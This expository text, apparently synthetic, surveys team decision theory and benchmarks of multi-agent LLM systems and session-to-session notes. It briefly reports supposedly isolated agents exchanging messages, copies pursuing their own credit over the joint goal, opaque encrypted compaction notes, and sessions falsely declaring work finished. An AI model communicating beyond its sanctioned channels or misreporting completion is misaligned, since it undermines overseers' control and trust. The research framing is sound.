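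The problem is hard because the agent uses one rule several times, which makes its expected payoff a polynomial in the rule's probabilities, such as 1 + 2p(1 − p). The paper shows that any polynomial can arise this way, and maximizing polynomials is hard in general. The problem is still NP-hard if the agent can tell its decisions apart but forgets what it did at the earlier ones, as with numbered copies. Dec-POMDPs, the multi-step team problems in the tiger section, are even harder because a short description can represent an enormous game tree.

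An easier goal is a rule that the agent would have no reason to abandon at any single decision. Whether a rule meets this goal depends on what one copy should assume about the others. Suppose two copies each choose L, C or R, and earn 5 if one chooses L and the other R, but otherwise nothing. Both currently choose C. According to causal decision theory, a copy considering a change should assume that the other will still choose C, so it would gain nothing by changing. According to evidential decision theory, it should assume that the other will make the same change. If each then tosses its own coin to choose between L and R, they earn 2.5 on average.

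Every optimal rule passes both tests, but "both C" passes only the causal one. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the rules that pass the causal test are exactly those that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, so gradient methods can stop at any of them. Finding such a rule to very high precision is hard in the worst case, but the 2024 paper lists fast algorithms for moderate precision. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares search methods on 61 problems. In these tests, regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better so far, consistently beat standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. Like the gradient methods, it looks for rules that satisfy the first-order conditions, and these rules may not be optimal.

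### Agents who don't mention what they know

Instances that work together usually have different information and can exchange messages. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a test for this situation. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know seven facts, which make the right choice, North Hill, look unattractive. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two facts rule out the tunnel to East Town. An agent that knows the river level but not about the dam has little reason to think the level is important.

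Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks, with ten sessions per task. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. In a smaller trial, human groups also did worse after discussion (38.5%) than with all the facts (60.4%).

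To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so most of the loss came from missing information.

This loss differs from the one in the tiger problem, where the agents couldn't talk and even the best joint policy did worse than pooling their information would have. The HiddenBench agents could have exchanged everything, so a good joint policy would have done nearly as well as one fully informed agent. But nobody had given them such a policy or told them that their information differed, and team theory assumes that the members know both.

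On three of the tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Accuracy rose more when the researchers gave the agents a fixed procedure, in effect supplying part of the joint policy. Each agent first shares one or two relevant facts and a reason why the favourite option may be wrong. After two such rounds, the agents weigh the evidence and vote. On the 18 tasks, this procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0%, and two Gemini models reached 72.7% and 74.3%.

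The tasks are harder than most teamwork because they are designed so that the shared facts point to a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without all of them. The average scores therefore don't show how often ordinary teams of agents would fail.

### Divided data and larger teams

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested teams made entirely of copies of one model. They divided the data for a calculation equally among 2 to 100 agents, who could communicate by direct message, broadcast or shared files. Every agent then had to give the complete answer. The average success rate across 30 tasks and all team sizes was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

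The amount of data grew with the team, so the experiment also measured how well a single agent did when given all the data. The table gives success rates for GPT-OSS-120B. The simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, only require combining partial results. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

| Shares of data | Simplest tasks, one agent | Simplest tasks, team | Hardest tasks, one agent | Hardest tasks, team |
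|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the team and the single agent to coordination rather than task difficulty, which is reasonable for comparisons within a row. But the single agent's success on the simplest tasks also falls from 96.7% to 20.0% as the data grow, so much of the decline from row to row would happen even with a single agent.

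They classified the failures in about 300 runs, half of which succeeded. In 37.2% of the runs, agents submitted answers before they had enough information. For example, one agent in a team of 100 answered after hearing from only 28 others. In 28.6%, agents had received all the data but made calculation errors, such as answering 619 instead of 620. In 29.9%, the agents ended with different answers. A run could show more than one of these problems.

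Missing information was therefore the most common problem here too, although the paper emphasizes more the agents' difficulty in combining the information they had. Wrong calculations played a larger part than in HiddenBench, probably because HiddenBench agents only have to weigh a few facts.

The agents also used their labels much as the numbered copies do. When 20 copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 looked for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to agent 0, although nobody had appointed a leader. No agent had better data than the others, so they probably chose agent 0 because of its label. Such a leader helped with simple tasks but reduced success on the hardest ones, where it received more data than it could process.

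### Two programmers with separate copies of the code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. They work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two versions and run the tests for both features. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 software libraries, and the two features in a task often require changes to the same lines.

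Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often, so the models could do many of the tasks that the pairs failed. Khatua and colleagues found that, on average across the five models tested, the success rate was 30% lower for pairs than for single agents.

Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that exchanged a plan at the start had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. But agents that had agreed on which lines each would edit sometimes didn't discuss which values their code should use, and the merged program then failed its tests.

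The researchers also read 50 failed runs closely. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its work and its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% the agents failed to exchange something important, for example when one didn't answer a direct question. In the largest group, the partner had received the information and could write the code, but it failed to work out what the other agent's plan meant for its own.

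In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some decline would happen even without coordination problems. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, overall success would be 57% with three features and 47% with four. The observed rates are lower, but three sets of tasks are too few to estimate the difference reliably.

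All these experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### A lead agent with parallel workers

A common remedy is to have a lead agent divide the work, assign each part to a worker and combine the results. In the ten-task example, the lead would give each copy a number.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this arrangement with a single agent and with three other kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget for each. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a lead agent did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the previous ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent succeeded more than 45% of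 the time.

The lead agent can also catch mistakes. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4 in teams with a lead agent. Their predictive model used the features of a task and arrangement to identify the best arrangement in 87% of new cases. It explained only 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting how well it will work.

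An equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it leaves each team member with less to work with than a single agent. Developers often give a team a larger total budget instead. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that agents use 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), but they don't state the baseline. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in web development, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, although the total kept rising as the team grew.

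A lead agent reads the workers' reports rather than everything they saw, so the result depends on what each worker leaves out. Much the same happens when one instance passes a written note to another.

### Training the team

Researchers can train agents to work together instead of writing a procedure for them. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) models this as a Dec-POMDP in which each agent observes only its own context and sending a message counts as one of its actions. Each agent therefore has to learn both when a message is worth sending and how to do its own part of the task.

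In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) reward the whole team of agents for the quality and speed of its work and subtract a penalty for coordination. The training algorithm uses information from the whole team, but after training each agent acts on its own information. Qiu and colleagues report that the team's code passed 74.6% of tests and that the team worked three times as fast as a single agent on writing tasks. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) replaces the numerical reward with comparisons between the agents' joint solution and one from another model.

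A higher score after such training could come from better teamwork, from the agents getting better at their individual tasks, or both. Giving a single agent all the information and testing it before and after training would help to separate the two effects.

### Are the instances really a team?

Team theory assumes a common objective, but copies of a model with identical weights and instructions don't necessarily have one. Suppose two copies are each instructed to earn as much credit for themselves as possible. Each can work on task A, worth 3, or task B, worth 1, and they split the credit equally if they choose the same task. If both choose A, each earns 1.5, and neither gains by switching to B for 1. Together they produce 3, although one copy on each task would produce 4. Numbering the copies and assigning tasks by number doesn't help, because the copy assigned to B would earn more by sharing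 A.

Something similar may affect CooperBench. It counts a run as successful only if both features work, but each agent sees only its own feature and has the goal of getting that one into the merged program. Some of the failures may therefore come from the way CooperBench divides the goal. To show that instances share an objective, a tester would need to see which one an agent favours when its own assignment conflicts with the joint result.

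A shared policy is also less useful if the members can't predict what it will do. Each of Nayyar's controllers could always calculate the rule the other was applying. Two instances of one model have the same rule in their weights, but neither can necessarily work out what the other will do given a different context. The CooperBench pairs were copies of the same model and still misjudged each other's work.

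Designers can also be wrong about the information structure. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. If the ten copies in the task example could do the same, they could divide up the tasks, and the limit of 6.5 would no longer apply.

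## Sessions and modules that pass on only a note

The copies in the last section worked side by side, but AI systems also work in sequence. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Many tasks need more than that, so a new session has to continue from whatever the previous one left behind. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

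If the first session leaves a short note for the second, the two sessions are a dynamic team, because the first member's action, writing the note, affects what the second observes. The information structure is nonclassical because the second session receives the note but not the information behind it. The same is true of two modules in one system if the first passes only a summary to the second.

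### One bit for four files

Suppose one of a program's four files contains a fault, and each file is equally likely to contain it. The first session learns which file is faulty but can leave only one bit. The second session sees the bit and has time to inspect only one file. The payoff is 1 if the second session finds the fault and 0 otherwise.

Without a code, the second session finds the fault with probability 1/4. With a code, the first session can leave a 0 if the fault is in file 1 or 2 and a 1 if it is in file 3 or 4. The second session then inspects file 1 after a 0 and file 3 after a 1, and succeeds with probability 1/2. No code does better, because the second session inspects only one file for each value of the bit and so can find at most two of the four possible faults.

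The writer and the reader each have 16 possible rules, which makes 256 joint policies, and 48 of these reach 1/2. The two rules have to match to reach 1/2, as in the example of the baker's decorated loaf.

Now suppose the writer always leaves a 0 and the reader always inspects file 1. Making the bit informative wouldn't help the writer, because the reader ignores it, and the reader gains nothing by using a bit that is always 0. This plan is therefore a person-by-person optimum, although it succeeds only half as often as the team optimum.

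### Improving the writer and the reader in turn

Single policy updating, which improves one member's rule at a time, makes no progress from the uninformative plan. This plan is easier to escape than "both B" in the first section, because the writer loses nothing by changing. If the writer picks one of its 16 equally good rules at random, 14 of them make the bit informative, and the reader's next update then raises the success rate to 1/2. But real notes take time and text to write, and if leaving a 1 lowers the payoff by even 0.01, the writer does strictly better by always leaving a 0.

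Gradual training has a similar problem. Suppose the writer leaves a 0 with probability 1/2 + a when the fault is in file 1 or 2, and 1/2 − a otherwise. After a 0, the reader inspects files 1 and 2 with probability 1/4 + b each and files 3 and 4 with probability 1/4 − b each. After a 1, it does the reverse. The team then succeeds with probability

1/4 + 2ab.

If either a or b is zero, changing the other has no effect. If both are 0.01, the gain is only 0.0002, so two members who start close to random get very little feedback from training.

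A developer who trains the reader while the notes are still poor may therefore produce a reader that ignores them. Better notes would then not help, and the developer might wrongly conclude that notes don't matter. To avoid this, the developer can train the writer and reader together, starting with notes that already carry some information, or start with a reader that already responds sensibly to notes. For example, if the reader inspects file 1 after a 0 and file 3 after a 1, the writer needs only one update to reach 1/2.

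### Messages in the work itself

In Witsenhausen's counterexample, the first controller can signal only by changing the number that the second must estimate, and the objective penalizes that change. In the four-file example, the bit serves only as a signal, sending it carries no penalty, and the reader always sees it correctly. The only limits are the bit's size and the need for the writer and reader to use the same code.

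A session that edits a program often sends both kinds of message, because the next session reads the code as well as any note. A published summary of Anthropic's post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists a failure in which later sessions saw the progress already made and wrongly declared the whole project finished. Those sessions were like the bakery's seller, who sees the loaves on the shelf but not the orders behind them.

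The earlier session could signal through the code, for example by adding a failing test for every missing feature, but this work is unnecessary if the next session already knows what is missing. Anthropic's remedy relies mainly on explicit messages. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2026 conference talk, a first agent turns the request into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests. The agent also sets up a progress file, a version history and a start-up script. The team stored the feature list in a structured data format because its models were less likely to overwrite it than if it were ordinary formatted text.

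### Summaries, plans and logs

Many systems continue a long conversation by replacing its earlier part with a summary, which developers call compaction. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic contrasts this with a context reset, which clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a structured handoff. Anthropic used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it tended to finish work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, and compaction alone didn't solve this. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost this tendency, so Anthropic dropped the resets.

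OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presents the company's first model trained to work across several context windows by compaction. The model compacts its session whenever it nears the context window limit. In internal tests, it has worked on tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI ran all the published evaluations with compaction on, so they don't show how much compaction contributed.

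Some of these notes aren't in ordinary language. When developers use compaction through OpenAI's API, they receive an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

Users can also have OpenAI's coding agent keep a written plan. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* includes a template that instructs the writer to assume a reader who has only the current files and the plan, with no memory of earlier plans. This in effect gives the writer the information structure, which the HiddenBench agents in the last section were not given. OpenAI says a very similar file has let the agent work for more than seven hours from one prompt.

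A writer usually has to decide what to keep before knowing what the reader will need. Suppose the first session has the answers to two unrelated yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely for each, and the second session will have to answer one of them, chosen at random. If a one-bit note gives the answer to the first question, the reader has to guess when asked the second, so it is right 75% of the time. No other one-bit note does better. If the reader could look up one answer after learning the question, it would always be right, although it would still receive only one bit.

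Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes this argument against relying on summaries alone, calling them "irreversible decisions". It describes a service that stores the full record of a session outside the context window, so the model can fetch any part later. The reader can then access everything the writer saw, but has to know where to look. Anthropic has since added a scheduled process that acts as another team member between the writers and the readers. The process, which *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls "dreaming", reviews past sessions and reorganizes the memories that later sessions use.

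### Planners and executors

The 2026 post on long-running applications also describes three agents that communicate through files. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it and reports faults. Anthropic told the planner to avoid detailed technical instructions, because an error there would spread to everything the generator built. Team theory also suggests leaving choices that depend on the code to the generator because, unlike the planner, it will see the code as it develops.

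Before each stage of the work, the generator and the evaluator also agreed on what would count as finished. One agreement had 27 criteria. Settling the criteria first is like agreeing on a code before sending the bit, since both sides then interpret the finished work the same way.

When Anthropic asked for a program for making video games, a single agent produced one whose games didn't respond to input. The three agents produced a working one, at more than 20 times the cost. One pair of runs can't show which part of the arrangement helped, but Anthropic later removed parts one at a time. Without the planner, the generator started building without a specification and produced an application with fewer features. With a newer model, Anthropic could drop the separate stages and run the evaluator only once, at the end.

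*MEM* (2026) uses a similar division in robotics. A high-level policy reads its previous note, its recent observations and the goal, then writes the next instruction and a new note. For example, a robot cleaning a kitchen might note that the plate is already in the cabinet. The researchers gave a language model the past instructions, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to summarize whatever still mattered. The high-level policy learned to produce similar summaries. Imitation teaches the policy to write sensible notes from the start, but it doesn't directly reward notes that help later steps succeed.

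### Training a model to write and use its notes

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did use the final result as the reward. Its model reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens to answer a question about it. After each chunk, the model overwrites a memory of 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers using only the question and the memory.

The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question. If an attempt does better than average, the algorithm reinforces the answer and every note in that attempt. It therefore treats a useful note as a bad one if the attempt ends with a wrong answer. Since one model writes and reads all the notes, each update changes both how it writes them and how it reads them.

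The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a model with 14 billion parameters and for two comparison models without the memory.

| Document length in tokens | 7,000 | 56,000 | 448,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to use the memory | 80.5 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Original model | 75.0 | 54.7 | 10.9 | 2.3 | no result |
| Original model's long-context version | 60.2 | 57.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | no result |

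The training documents, at about 60,000 tokens each, required only 12 successive notes, while the longest documents required about 700. Facts from early in a document also survived. In documents of 448,000 tokens, accuracy was 3.9 points higher when the important facts were at the start and a fifth of the way in than when they were scattered at random.

Without training, the same procedure did better than the original model on these documents, but its accuracy still fell substantially as they got longer. On a set of shorter, denser documents, it helped little or did harm. Training therefore considerably improved the use of the memory. But the writer in these tests has the question from the start, which makes its task easier than that of a session that must write its note without information about the next session's task.

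Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for the answers to several questions in one task. After each search, the model writes a new note that combines its reasoning with the information it is keeping, and the system deletes the older text. The note has no length limit, but it stayed short. Training used tasks with two questions. The table shows the average number of exactly correct answers per task.

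| Model | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, full history | 0.732 | 1.55 | 0.567 |
| 7 billion, full history | 0.268 | 0.87 | 0.165 |
| 7 billion, told to use notes but not trained to | 0.262 | 0.97 | 0.396 |
| MEM1 | 0.709 | 1.87 | 1.97 |

With 16 questions, MEM1's context peaked at an average of 1,040 tokens, compared with 3,840 for the larger model. MEM1 scored over three times as high but still answered only 12% of the questions correctly. The agents had at most 20 turns, little more than one search per question, so the low scores don't come only from bad notes.

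The systems in the third and fourth rows use the same arrangement of notes, so the difference between them comes mostly from training, though some of it probably comes from better searching rather than better notes. In a shopping test, GPT-4o's score fell from 25.5 to 13.8 when it was told to use the notes without being trained to. MEM1, which was trained on this kind of task, scored 70.9. A capable model can evidently score much lower when it has to discard text that it hasn't learned to summarize well. Zhou and colleagues point out that their method needs tasks with a result that a program can check, which many open-ended tasks don't have.

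*REMORY* (2026) trains the writer but not the reader. The reader receives an ordinary summary and a second note made of numerical vectors. Training adjusts the second note until the reader responds much as it would to the full history. On 92 queries that test coverage and citations, the reader scored 43.41 with the full text, 39.84 with the summary alone and 43.39 with both notes. When the extra space held more text instead of the vectors, it scored 39.78. These differences are small for 92 queries, but they fit the earlier point that a writer can improve alone if the reader already responds to its notes.

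*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) shows where the learning signal can disappear. Its agent overwrites a fixed-size summary after each segment of experience, and training traces every later error back through all the earlier summaries. The paper points out that each summary affects the next only through the model's attention to it. If the model gave a summary no attention, later errors would provide no information about how to improve it, just as the writer in the formula learns nothing when b is zero.

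### Where the comparison is weak

The bit in the four-file example means nothing until the members agree on its meaning. Language models share a language before any joint training, so one session can write "the fault is in file 3" and the next will usually interpret it correctly. Such a pair starts well away from the uninformative plan, which helps explain why untrained notes more than doubled the score of the 7-billion-parameter model on 16 questions. The main difficulty is then deciding what to include in the note. Notes made of vectors are closer to the one-bit example, because they get their meaning from training. *REMORY* first trains its notes so that the reader can predict the original text from them, so they carry some information before the second stage of training begins.

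The theory also requires a probability for every possible state. This is easy with four files, but nobody can list every program, fault and later request that might come up in a coding session, let alone give each a probability. So nobody can calculate the best possible note or how far a trained writer's notes fall short of it.

Even the usual upper limit, the score with the full history, is unreliable. In team theory, a reader with the full history can do at least as well as one with a note. But the long-context model in the first table, which was supposed to handle a million tokens, got every answer wrong at 896,000, while the model with the short memory got three quarters right. The full-history score therefore shows how much a note loses only when the model can use that history well.
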